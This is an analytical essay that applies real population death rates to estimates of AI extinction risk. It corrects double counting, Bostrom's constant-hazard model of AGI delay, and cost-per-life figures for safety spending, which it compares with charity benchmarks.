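Even at the end of the thirty years, he has a 94.7 percent chance of not having died of natural causes, so the corrected figure can't be lower than 3.7 percent × 0.947, or 3.5 percent. If the AI risk is spread evenly over the period, the figure is about 3.6 percent, because most of his natural risk falls in the last ten years.

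The natural deaths need a matching correction, because some of them happen in futures where AI has already killed him. That lowers 5.3 to about 5.2 percent. His total chance of dying within thirty years is then 8.8 percent instead of 9.0, and AI's share of it is still about 41 percent. (With only the AI figure corrected, it would be slightly lower, as nostalgebraist found.)

The mistake is small because a man of 23 is very likely to reach 53, but it would be large for older people. If the same 3.7 percent is spread evenly over thirty years, people around the world who are now in their sixties have only about a 2.3 percent chance of dying from AI, since many of them would die of something else first. The average for everyone alive today is about 3.2 percent.

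Uncertainty about the AI risk affects the young man's result far more than the double counting does. One reader noted that if the AI figure could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share of his early deaths could be anywhere from 6 to 87 percent. Another pointed out that Carlsmith's 7.9 percent covers any catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses power, including ones that leave people alive. The chance of being killed should therefore be lower, unless 7.9 percent is an underestimate.

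nostalgebraist had a deeper complaint, which was that the 41 percent shouldn't motivate anybody. People who die young are bound to die of things that kill the young, so a bus is a likelier cause than Alzheimer's disease, but that is no reason to care more about buses. The statistic would be a good guide to action only for someone who placed no value on life after 2052. The author agreed that selfishness alone wouldn't justify working on AI safety, since one person can change the risk so little. But he answered that a death at 25 costs many more years than a death at 85, which is a fair reason to give early causes of death extra weight. It doesn't rescue the 41 percent, though, because a cut-off at thirty years ignores everything that could kill him afterwards.

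### A simulation from 2023

Another pseudonymous author on the forum avoided the double counting with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random lives and counts how each one ends. A simulated person who dies of natural causes before AGI can't die from AI later.

The author, born in 2001 and living in the United States, used these inputs:

- The chance of a natural death at each age came from the US life table for men, with no change in death rates before AGI.
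- The date of AGI came from the general-AI question on Metaculus, to which he fitted a curve with a median of 2034.
- The chance of surviving AGI was his own pessimistic estimate, which rose with later dates and levelled out at 98 percent.
- If humanity survived, there was an 80 percent chance that AI would eventually be used to stop ageing. This would take five years on average, with a wide spread.

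In the simulation, he died before AGI in 10 percent of lives and from AGI in 35 percent. He lived to see the end of ageing in 43 percent. In 11 percent he survived AGI but nobody ever stopped ageing, and in the remaining 1 percent he survived AGI but died before ageing ended.

The 10 percent is the figure closest to the surviving share, because the other 90 percent of his simulated lives lasted until AGI. Using only the median date would understate his risk of dying before AGI. An American man of 22 has only about a 2 percent chance of dying in the eleven years from 2023 to 2034, and most of the deaths before AGI come from simulations in which it arrives many decades later.

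In the results, people born earlier were more likely to die before AGI. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most common outcomes were death from AGI and the chance of a very long life.

He then tried less pessimistic assumptions with slower progress. He tripled the time until AGI, which put the median at 2056, and lowered the risk of everyone dying from 15 percent if AGI came in 2023 to 1 percent by 2060. (In his summary he mentions doubling the time, but a median of 2056 requires tripling it.) Under these assumptions, most people had only a 1 to 4 percent chance of dying from AGI. The most common outcomes were either dying before AGI or living to see the end of ageing.

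A reader called the five-year average for stopping ageing an "extremely wild claim", because experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age. That criticism applies to the estimate of what happens to people who survive AGI, so it doesn't change the 10 percent who die before AGI or the 35 percent who die from it.

Newer forecasts have made many of the inputs to both models outdated. Cotra's dates imply roughly a 47 percent chance of AGI by 2052 (the young man's 3.7 percent divided by 7.9 percent), before accounting for the chance that he dies first. The 2026 Metaculus forecast gives a 75 percent chance of AGI by October 2036, and its median is more than three years earlier than the 2034 used in the simulation.

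The Forecasting Research Institute survey is the exception. Its experts gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century. Combined with their dates, that implies about a 42 percent chance of AGI by 2052 and a 50 percent chance by around 2057, which is close to the slow version of the simulation. A reader who trusts these experts can still use the old dates.

With the faster forecast, far fewer young people would die before AGI. The four dates in the table give a man born in 2001 about a 2 percent chance of dying first. Including later dates would raise that figure, but at his age only dates several decades away would bring it back to 10 percent.

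## What goes wrong in the shortcut estimates used in arguments about delaying AI?

AGI can neither kill nor save people who die before it arrives. Some writers expect that a safe AGI would soon cure ageing. If they are right, nearly everyone who dies during a year of delay would have lived without the delay. Bostrom puts the toll at 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play.

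The trade-off can be written as a simple test. Suppose that launching AGI now would kill everyone with probability p₀, and that launching it after t years of safety research would do so with a lower probability, p₁. If nobody dies after a successful launch and only people alive today count, waiting saves lives when

(1 − p₁) × S(t) > 1 − p₀

The left side is the share of today's people who live until the later launch and survive it, and the right side is the share who survive an immediate launch. About 92 percent of today's people will still be alive in ten years, so if the risk starts at 20 percent, a ten-year delay has to lower it to about 13 percent to break even. About 0.75 percent of today's people die during a one-year delay, so that delay has to lower the same starting risk by 0.6 percentage points.

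The answer therefore depends on how fast today's people die, and people on both sides of the debate have used shortcuts to estimate that. In the 2025 LessWrong exchange about which people should count, a user called habryka posted figures that ChatGPT had produced. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on the same site, assumes a steady 60 million deaths a year. In Bostrom's model, one in forty of the remaining people dies each year. The table shows the share of today's people who would be dead under each assumption.

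| Years from now | UN medium projection | ChatGPT's figures | 60 million a year | One in forty a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| 20 | 17% | 25% | 15% | 39% |
| 30 | 28% | 49% | 23% | 53% |
| 40 | 40% | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| 50 | 52% | 86% | 38% | 71% |

### ChatGPT's mortality table

habryka posted the figures to show what follows if future people don't matter. On that view, he wrote, the priority would be to achieve immortality for the current generation, and building AGI would probably be the best bet. He rejects the view himself, and he thinks it much more likely than not that superintelligence would kill everyone.

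ChatGPT's ten-year estimate of 650 million deaths is close to the UN's projection of 630 million, but its thirty-year estimate is far too high. It estimates that 4.0 billion of the people alive today will die within thirty years, while the UN projects about 2.4 billion deaths in total over that time, including some 150 million among people not yet born. Reaching 4.0 billion would require an average of 133 million deaths a year, more than twice the present number. The UN projects a little under 100 million a year even in the mid-2050s.

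The fifty-year figure implies that only 1.1 billion people alive today would still be living, but the UN Population Fund expects about 2.1 billion people aged 65 or over in 2074, all of whom have already been born.

One of habryka's conclusions still holds after the correction. He wrote that if AGI took more than fifty years, most people now alive would die of ageing first, and the UN's figures imply that 52 percent will have died by then. But another of his estimates is too low. He reasoned that someone who cares only about the present eight billion should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction if the gamble could lengthen their lives by more than about 35 years. At even odds, the gain has to match the years they would lose, which is their average remaining life expectancy. Under the UN's death rates, people alive today will live an average of 38 of the next fifty years, and almost half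 will still be alive at the end, so their average remaining life expectancy is well above 38 years, probably in the upper forties.

The error matters most for long pauses. Suppose the risk is 50 percent now. With the UN's figures, a thirty-year pause saves lives if it reduces the risk to below 31 percent, but with ChatGPT's figures it would have to reduce the risk to below 2 percent.

habryka also described people with this outlook as willing to slow AI only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. He warned that a society that kept accepting a 1 percent risk every year for the sake of speed would more likely than not be extinct within a century. (The chance is 63 percent.) Another participant answered that AI is probably the last big choice of this kind, so the risks would not keep piling up.

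The same participant argued that a delay of about ten years could be worthwhile even for someone who counts only people alive today. During the delay, people would use AI systems at or somewhat below the level of top human experts, under close control, and hold off building anything far more capable. Over the ten years, 7.7 percent of people alive today would die. If the risk of catastrophe started at 50 percent, lowering it to 45 percent would justify the delay. A starting risk of 25 percent would have to fall below 19 percent, and a starting risk of 10 percent would have to fall below 2.5 percent. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who think the risk is large than for those who put it at 10 percent.

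The participant added that the controlled AIs might reduce deaths in the meantime. If they halved death rates from the start, a fall in risk from 25 to 22 percent would justify the ten years, but clinical trials and roll-out make such a quick improvement unlikely. The participant conceded that this outlook would not support the much longer pauses some campaigners want. Its practical importance is also limited, because the participant saw only about a 7 percent chance that the world would spend or delay nearly as much as even this outlook would justify.

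### Counting the dead twice

*Guys I might be an e/acc* uses a calculation to test how far its author supports a pause in AI development. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want to develop AI as fast as possible. The calculation assumes that AGI is forty years away, or fifty with a ten-year pause, and that the pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent. It also assumes that 60 million people die each year until AGI arrives, and that after that either everyone dies or people stop dying.

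The calculation multiplies the AI risk by eight billion in both cases, even though it also has 2.4 or 3.0 billion of those people dying before the catastrophe. The table corrects this and keeps all the other assumptions.

| Billions of people | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before AGI | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Expected deaths from AI, as in the post | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Total, as in the post** | **3.20** | **3.40** |
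| Today's people still alive when AGI arrives | 5.60 | 5.00 |
| Expected deaths from AI among them | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| **Corrected total** | **2.96** | **3.25** |

In the post, the pause results in 200 million extra deaths. The correction raises that to 290 million, which strengthens the case against the pause. Excluding people who would already be dead when the catastrophe came removes 240 million deaths from the total without a pause but only 150 million from the total with one, because the risk of catastrophe is higher without the pause.

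In the post's version, cutting the risk to 2.5 percent would have been enough for the pause to break even. In the corrected version, even removing the risk would not be enough, because 600 million of the 5.6 billion people still alive, or 10.7 percent, would die during the ten years of waiting, and the AI would have killed only 10 percent of them. A pause of a little under five years that halved the risk would break even.

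Using the UN's death rates strengthens the result again. The number of today's people who die before AGI rises to 3.26 billion without the pause and 4.29 billion with it. Adding the AI deaths brings the totals to 3.76 and 4.49 billion, so the pause leads to 730 million more deaths. A pause between the fortieth and fiftieth years adds especially many deaths because so many of today's people would be old by then. Halving a 10 percent risk would justify a pause of up to about six years if AGI were five years away, but at most two to three years if it were forty years away.

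The post's figure of 200 million is right if births replace everyone who dies, so that there are still eight billion people when AGI arrives. The author assumed a constant population and claimed to care about people who "will exist" as well as those who do. But the eight billion people exposed then include many who have not been born yet. Counting everyone alive when AGI arrives, and using the UN's figures, about 10 billion people would be exposed at either date. Halving the risk would save about 500 million expected lives, but more than a billion people would die during the ten years, so the pause would still lose more lives than it saved.

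A different estimate of the danger can reverse the answer. One commenter put the chance of doom at 60 percent. If the pause lowered it to 55 percent, the post's method would still give 200 million extra deaths, because it always subtracts 5 percent of eight billion people from the 600 million deaths during the wait. The corrected calculation slightly favors the pause, by about 10 million lives. When the danger is that high, AI would have killed most of the people who die during the pause anyway, so waiting adds fewer deaths.

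Another commenter asked about a pause that didn't reduce the danger and only delayed certain extinction by ten years. By the post's method, the pause would add 600 million deaths. That can't be right for people alive today, since they all die either way and the delay lets each of them live up to ten years longer. The commenter thought those extra years were obviously worth having, and a third reader suggested counting years of healthy life instead of deaths. The author at first accepted the strange conclusion, because a later apocalypse would cut short more lives if the population had grown, but then agreed that the date would hardly matter if the population stayed the same.

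#### What if AGI doesn't end death?

The calculation also assumes that a safe AGI would end death immediately, which several commenters doubted. One said even a superintelligent system could not work out the biology from first principles, and that ethical limits on human experiments would slow it down. The author replied that curing mortality probably wouldn't take more than ten years.

A slow cure doesn't much reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. If the cure arrives ten years after AGI, the people who die in those ten years would die with or without a pause, and the pause still postpones the cure by its full length. A partial cure lowers that number more. If AGI only halved death rates, many of the people lost during the pause would have died anyway. On the post's other assumptions, the corrected difference at the fifty-year mark would fall from 290 million lives to about 20 million.

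Commenters also objected to leaving out everyone born after AGI. One argued that if there would be a trillion future people, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save a billion of them in expectation, which is more lives than the pause could lose among people alive now. The author wasn't persuaded, having written that the gradual disappearance of humanity, with nobody suffering, would matter far less than the deaths of 200 million people. Mortality data can't settle that disagreement. The author also called the estimates "so approximate as to be relatively useless", and ended up only very weakly against a pause.

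### Bostrom's model and the constant hazard

Bostrom counts years of life, so living for another decade has some value in his model even if a catastrophe follows. In his basic model, everyone faces a yearly risk of death, m₀, until AGI arrives. If the launch succeeds, the risk falls to m₁, about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies. The chance of failure starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. With P(t) for the chance of failure after t years, the average number of years people can expect is

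E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time they live while waiting for the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, times the chance of surviving the launch, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Bostrom puts the risk of death before AGI at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. He starts with life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, subtracts the world's median age, a little over thirty, and rounds the result to forty years. He then turns that average into a constant hazard, so everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age.

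In his simplest comparison, between launching now and never launching, assuming a constant hazard barely affects the result. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching adds years on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. Replacing 40 with a figure in the upper forties lowers that limit by less than a percentage point.

Bostrom's constant hazard of 1/40 a year is seriously misleading when the question is how long to wait. At that rate, 88 percent of today's people would be alive after five years, 69 percent after fifteen and 47 percent after thirty. The UN's projection gives 96, 88 and 72 percent. Bostrom's rate would also mean about 205 million deaths among today's population in the first year, or some 560,000 a day. That is more than three times his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.75 percent of the population a year.

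The model uses a constant 2.5 percent yearly risk of death, which is about right for someone aged seventy. This gives a plausible average of forty more years of life because a few people live extraordinarily long. The model implies that after a century, 8 percent of today's population, or about 680 million people, would still be alive even without any help from AI. In reality, deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people die in the first years than in the model, and hardly anyone survives the century.

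#### What realistic ages do to a short delay

Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay in Bostrom's model is then only 8.1 months, because the loss and gain from waiting almost cancel out. The first year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and since 80 percent of them would have survived an immediate launch, the loss is also two points. At the real death rate of 0.75 percent, the loss is only 0.6 points.

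The full calculation needs one change to the model. In place of m₀ it uses h(t), the yearly death rate among today's people t years from now, which is about 0.75 percent at first and about 0.9 percent after ten years, because a group that nobody can join gets older. Everyone who survives a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years, so the calculation needs only the total number of survivors, whatever their ages. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

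(h(t) − m₁) / (h(t) + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 10.5 percent when a tenth goes each year. With Bostrom's constant hazard the formula gives 18.6 percent, which a 20 percent risk reaches in 8.1 months. With the UN's death rates it gives about 7 percent, which takes nine and a half years.

The last column below applies this formula to the UN's death rates. The delays in the third column are Bostrom's own.

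| Initial risk | Risk removed each year | Bostrom's best delay | With the UN's death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 16.5 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 20 years |

Even with realistic ages, launching at once can be best when the initial risk is only 5 percent or when safety research makes very little progress. But where Bostrom's model gives a short delay as best, the corrected model gives a longer one, sometimes much longer.

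The choice of death rates makes a large difference to the model's results. An immediate launch with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life. Waiting nine and a half years lowers that average to about 1,030 with Bostrom's death rates but raises it to about 1,210 with the UN's.

Using the world average also ignores big differences between people. With the same initial risk and the same progress in safety research, the best delay, calculated from a world life table, is about seven months for a 70-year-old and more than seventeen years for a 30-year-old. A reader of Bostrom's paper complained that it took the point of view of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The reader was objecting to its neglect of other ways to extend life, but the death rate the paper uses is also fairly close to that of such a person.

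Bostrom writes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry and that the young could put up with longer delays, but the risk of death in his formulas never depends on age. In an appendix to the paper, the hazard changes once, when AGI first becomes possible, but by the same amount for everyone. One reader rebuilt the model and found a misprint in the table of best delays, where 14.3 years should be 31.4, but kept the constant hazard.

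Bostrom's fuller models are less sensitive to the error. One of them values each future year 3 percent less than the year before and treats life after AGI as twice as good as life now, so postponing that better life is a loss even if no one dies in the meantime. With an initial risk of 20 percent and a tenth of it removed each year, using the UN's death rates raises the best delay in this model from zero to a little over two years. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to about 10.5.

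Bostrom's final advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system to study, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. His argument for moving quickly depends on death rates, although his argument for the late pause doesn't depend on them much. If a launch was safe and cured ageing, bringing it forward by five years would save 12 percent of people alive today at Bostrom's death rate, but only 4 percent at the real one.

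#### Would everyone get the 1,400 years?

Correcting for mortality doesn't fix the model if the benefit it assumes never arrives. Bostrom did consider a case in which a successful AGI adds only twenty years to the average life, perhaps because ageing remains unsolved. In a choice between launching immediately and never launching, people would then gain on average only if the risk of catastrophe were below 33 percent, down from 97 percent.

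Readers questioned whether everyone would get the treatments, since rich people or powerful countries might keep them for themselves, or poor countries might wait decades. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live 1,400 years. In that case, the average life in a world of eight billion people would grow by less than five hours.

Other readers thought that medicine might extend life without AGI, so fewer people would die during a delay. In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify slower AI development. He also agreed about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, although very few people have signed up for it. In the 2025 LessWrong exchange, a participant pointed out that the AI industry was spending around $200 billion a year on research, compared with less than $10 billion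 for longevity, and proposed moving the money to longevity. habryka guessed that AGI would still be the faster route, because humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither had an estimate of what longevity research could achieve with $200 billion a year.

#### What about the generations after ours?

The strongest objections to Bostrom's paper concern the people it leaves out. Unlike a failed surgery, which kills one patient, a failed AI launch kills everyone and leaves no future generations. One critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by the paper's reasoning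 he has more to gain from haste than most people.

Bostrom replied that he was studying one moral outlook at a time and didn't claim that this one was correct. He said it might still deserve some weight, and he thought governments came closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and even a modest concern for later generations changes the model's answer considerably.

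The reader who found the misprint asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The calculation started with a 20 percent risk that fell by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate, the delay grew from eight months with no such sacrifice to eleven years with it, which would bring the risk at launch down to 6.3 percent. With the UN's death rates, the same sacrifice would allow a delay of about 25 years and bring the risk down to 1.4 percent.

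A rule that counts only the living would not postpone AGI forever, though the same reader worried that it would. The reader argued that if the best delay is three years today, it will still be three years next year, because a new set of people will be alive. This overlooks the safety research done in the meantime. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a certain level, and the risk gets closer to that level each year. Updating the population lengthens the wait somewhat, since newborns keep the average death rate low. In the example with a 20 percent initial risk, a decision-maker who always counted everyone alive at the time would wait about a year longer than one who counted only the people alive today.

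## How much does the correction change the cost of saving a life?

The cost of saving a life is the money spent divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. If the money lowers the chance of an extinction thirty years away, only 72 percent of the people alive today would still be alive to benefit, so saving each life costs 38 percent more than it would if all of them were still alive. The increase is 14 percent for a catastrophe fifteen years away and 4 percent for one five years away.

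The cost of saving a year of life rises more than the cost of saving a life, because the people still alive would also be older. The increase is 11 percent if the catastrophe comes in five years, 42 percent if it comes in fifteen and 120 percent if it comes in thirty.

### From lives to years of life

If one person has ten years left to live and another has fifty, a catastrophe that killed them both tomorrow would take away sixty years of life in total. A catastrophe in thirty years would kill only the second person, who would lose twenty years. The delay halves the number of people killed but reduces the years of life lost by two thirds.

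For the whole population, the sum is

years lost = N × area under S(u) from u = t onwards = N × ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du

In any future year u, N × S(u) of today's people are still alive, so together they live N × S(u) person-years in that year. Adding these up over all future years gives the total years they have left, and dividing that total by N gives their average remaining life expectancy. A catastrophe at t eliminates the years after t.

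On the UN's medium projection, people alive today will live an average of 38.2 of the next fifty years. A rougher estimate for the period after that, which applies the 2026 world life table with death rates falling by 0.75 percent a year as before, adds another 9.8 years. The average person therefore has about 48 years left, and the 8.3 billion people alive in mid-2026 have about 400 billion years left in total.

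| Years until the catastrophe | Today's people still alive | Average years each has left | Years lost (billions) | Share of today's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 48 | 400 | 100% |
| 5 | 96% | 45 | 360 | 90% |
| 15 | 88% | 39 | 280 | 71% |
| 30 | 72% | 30 | 180 | 46% |

The total years of life that people alive today have left falls faster than the number of them still alive, because everyone uses up a year of life every year. In the first year, 8.3 billion people live through about 8.3 billion years, or 2 percent of the total, while only 0.75 percent of them die. By thirty years, 54 percent of the total is gone, but this is no loss to anybody, since people will have lived those years before the catastrophe.

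If death rates stayed at their 2026 level, the average would be 44.8 years instead of 48, and 42 percent of the total, instead of 46 percent, would be left after thirty years.

The result is quite different for someone who counts everyone exposed. In thirty years, the 3.9 billion people born between now and then would have about 270 billion years ahead of them, and today's people would have 180 billion. The total of about 450 billion is more than is at stake now. An older population doesn't necessarily have much less life ahead of it. Sanderson and Scherbov's *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age* makes this point with data for Germany, Japan and the United States. The world's average remaining lifetime would fall only from 48 years to about 46.

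### Why life expectancy minus age gives too few years

The 2018 cost model put the loss from everyone's sudden death at 247 billion years of life. It subtracted an average age of 38 from a world life expectancy of 70.5 years, then multiplied the remaining 32.5 years by 7.6 billion people.

Both inputs were inaccurate. GeoRank gives a life expectancy of 72.4 years for 2018, and the age groups in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* give an average age of 34.3 for 2026, which means the average was lower in 2018. But subtracting average age from life expectancy would be wrong even with perfect inputs. For 2026 it gives 73.8 − 34.3 = 39.5 years of remaining life, about five fewer than the 44.8 that the same death rates imply when applied age by age.

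Life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, so subtracting a survivor's age from it underestimates the years they have left. In GeoRank's table, a person of 38 can expect to live to 78.7, not to 73.8, the life expectancy at birth. The error is largest for the old. An 80-year-old has 8.5 years left on average, but the subtraction gives minus 6.2, which wrongly reduces the total. The method is right only for newborns. Bostrom's figure of forty remaining years came from the same subtraction.

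### What the 2018 model gives with better inputs

The model assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 each year. Spending a billion dollars in a year lowers that year's risk by a hundredth, or one in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 247 billion years of life saves an expected 247,000 years, at about $4,000 per year.

The published cost of $9,200 per year of life is an average over many combinations of inputs, with each input drawn from a range. Combinations in which money achieves very little have enormous costs, and they pull the average up. The published range was $1,500 to $26,000.

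Using 48 remaining years instead of 32.5 lowers the average to about $6,200. The figure of 48 is also fair for 2018, when the world's population was slightly younger but death rates were slightly higher. The correction makes protection cheaper here because the money is spent against the risk in the same year, so people don't have time to die of other causes first.

Deaths from other causes raise the cost per year of life saved when the money is spent later. The author had said only that later spending would be less attractive. A reader estimated the effect of spending the money a decade later by adding ten years to everyone's age, and found that the cost rose by a third, from $9,000 to about $12,000 per year of life. With the UN's death rates, 80 percent of the years are still at stake after a decade, so the cost rises by a quarter, from $6,200 to about $7,800.

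If the spending continued for a hundred years, the average cost of saving a year of life among people alive today would be much higher. They would live about 48 of those hundred years on average, so the share of them still alive would also average about 48 percent over the century. An average of 31 percent of their years would still be at stake, which brings the cost to around $20,000 per year of life.

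In reply to another reader, the author said that a single payment of a billion dollars that cut the risk for the whole century would be a hundred times better value, or somewhat less for people who weight later years by the share of the original population still alive. Using the same 31 percent, it would be about 31 times better value for those people.

### Two cheaper estimates

A reader commented under the same model with a far more hopeful calculation. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and that an extra billion dollars of safety research cuts that risk by a hundredth. Then

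$1 billion / (10% × 1% × 8 billion lives) = $125 per life

If the risk is spread evenly over the fifty years, an average of 76 percent of today's people would be alive when the catastrophe came. The billion dollars would then save 6.1 million people instead of 8 million, so each life costs about $160 to save. That cost would be $130 if all of the risk fell in the next ten years and $260 if it all fell in the fiftieth year.

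But the reader wanted to help both people alive today and anyone born during the reader's lifetime. If the reader lives another fifty years, the count should include everyone alive when the catastrophe comes. That averages about 9.5 billion people over the period, which lowers the cost of saving a life to about $105. The published $125 is therefore too high for this group, although it is too low if only people alive today count.

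The 2022 forum post estimates that spending an extra $100 million a year for thirty years, or $3 billion in all, would save eight million lives, at $375 per life. Its 10 percent risk comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and covers a century. The correction more than doubles the cost per life, to about $780, if that risk is spread evenly over the hundred years, and raises it to $430 if all of the risk is spread over the next thirty.

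The post compared that with rough estimates for other causes:

| Cause | Published cost per life, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

On these figures, the correction can change how the causes rank by cost. Before the correction, work on AI risk is slightly cheaper than work on animal welfare, but after it, AI work is more expensive if the catastrophe is more than about twenty years away. Its lead over work on nuclear war and pandemics stays the same if those dangers follow the same timetable, since the same people die of other causes in the meantime. The lead grows if the AI catastrophe would come earlier.

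The swap with animal welfare means little, because the post itself treated gaps of ten or even a hundred times as too small to trust. A commenter also noted that strictly counting only those alive now worsens the animal figure far more. Farmed chickens live from forty days to two years, and a campaign against cages usually helps later flocks, so almost none of the animals it helps are alive at the time of the donation.

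The pandemic estimate shows how much judgement went into the table. It began with a paper in which spending $250 billion lowers the risk by a hundredth, or $104,167 per life. The post cut this to $1,000, about a hundred times less, because the paper describes its estimate as conservative. For nuclear war, the post says it assumes the same returns on spending, but it uses $25 billion. With $250 billion, the cost would be $12,500 per life.

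The post also quoted $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risks in general, based on a proposal to fund work that lowers the total risk by a hundredth of a percentage point for $100 million to $1 billion. Another commenter objected that this is what the proposer was willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone can do the work for that amount. The proposal also relied partly on refuges to help civilisation recover. Refuges might save humanity's future, but they wouldn't save most of the people alive at the time, so the risk reduction they provide shouldn't be multiplied by eight billion lives, whatever the date of the catastrophe.

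### Did the economists allow for other deaths?

The two best-known arguments for heavy government spending on these risks both make an allowance, in different ways.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts with the value that US agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person. His model assumes that the danger comes at a single moment, five to twenty years from now, and that a typical American is forty and has forty years left to live. If the danger is ten years away, that person will have only thirty years left when it comes, so Jones lowers the value of the life to $7.5 million.

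That is an adjustment for years of life, and it slightly overdoes it. His typical person is certain to live exactly forty more years and therefore loses a fortieth of the total every year. In a real population some people die early and stop using up years, while others live well past the average. Ten years from now, 80 percent of the world's remaining years would still be at stake, compared with his 75 percent. After twenty years the figures are 62 and 50 percent. (Americans are older than the world average, so the right figures for them are a little lower.)

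Jones finds that if spending could halve a 1 percent risk ten years away, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Solving his equation again with the world's figure of 80 percent gives 16.5 percent, and leaving out the adjustment gives 18.9 percent. For a danger twenty years away, the three results are 10.2, 11.5 and 14.5 percent.

Those are large sums, but other inputs change the answer more. Halving the risk to 0.5 percent lowers the ten-year figure from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP, and at a risk of 0.1 percent, the best amount to spend is zero. When Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges ten million times, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

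In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put the combined chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85 percent over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. When they calculate an American's risk of being killed in one, they account for the 6.45 percent of Americans they expect to die of other causes within the decade, and arrive at about 1 percent.

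The 6.45 percent figure comes from a headcount, so it is too low for a country with immigration. In INED's table, Northern America has 8.9 deaths per thousand people a year, and migration adds about 3.7 people per thousand. The true share of people who die within ten years is probably closer to 9 percent. The conclusion doesn't change, because the risk still rounds to 1 percent.

In their main calculation, a package of measures costing $400 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They treat all of the benefit as arriving after ten years and discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

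Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80 percent of the American years of life saved in 2035 would belong to Americans living in 2025. The benefit to those Americans is therefore about $517 billion, still more than the cost. The 20 percent reduction is cautious, because removing only the people who die of other causes first would have lowered the benefit by 7 to 9 percent.

A longer horizon would weaken their case, mostly because of discounting rather than mortality. If the benefit came after twenty years, discounting at 7 percent would cut it to $328 billion, which is less than the cost even before subtracting the people who would have died by then. Their more realistic assumptions raise the benefit far more than mortality reduces it. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a discount rate of 3 percent and the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is over twenty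 times the cost.

### What matters more than mortality

In both the 2018 model and the $125 comment, a billion dollars is assumed to cut the risk by a hundredth. With the model's central inputs, saving a life costs about $130,000, roughly a thousand times as much as in the comment. A factor of ten comes from the size of the risk, which is 1 percent in the model and 10 percent in the comment. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from how long the billion dollars lowers the risk, which is one year in the model and the whole period in the comment.

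Compared with that, multiplying the cost by 1.4 or even 2.2 is a modest change. Another reader of the model had helped build the older model, which valued each death at 25 years of healthy life. The older model assumed that 10,000 researchers, costing £50,000 each per year for ten years, would lower the risk by one percentage point, which gave a cost of £2 per year of healthy life. The reader later thought that figure should have been at least ten to a hundred times higher.

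However, the estimate also omits some benefits. Research that prevents an extinction would often prevent smaller disasters too, and these may be much more likely. One commenter said they wouldn't be surprised if counting them raised the value of the research tenfold.

The correction is worth making despite the uncertainty. Ages and death rates are among the few inputs that anyone can look up, and if we count only people alive today, leaving out deaths from other causes always makes the cost of saving a life look too low.

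### Compared with charities that save children

People usually compare these figures with the cost of saving a life from malaria. GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its list *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets.

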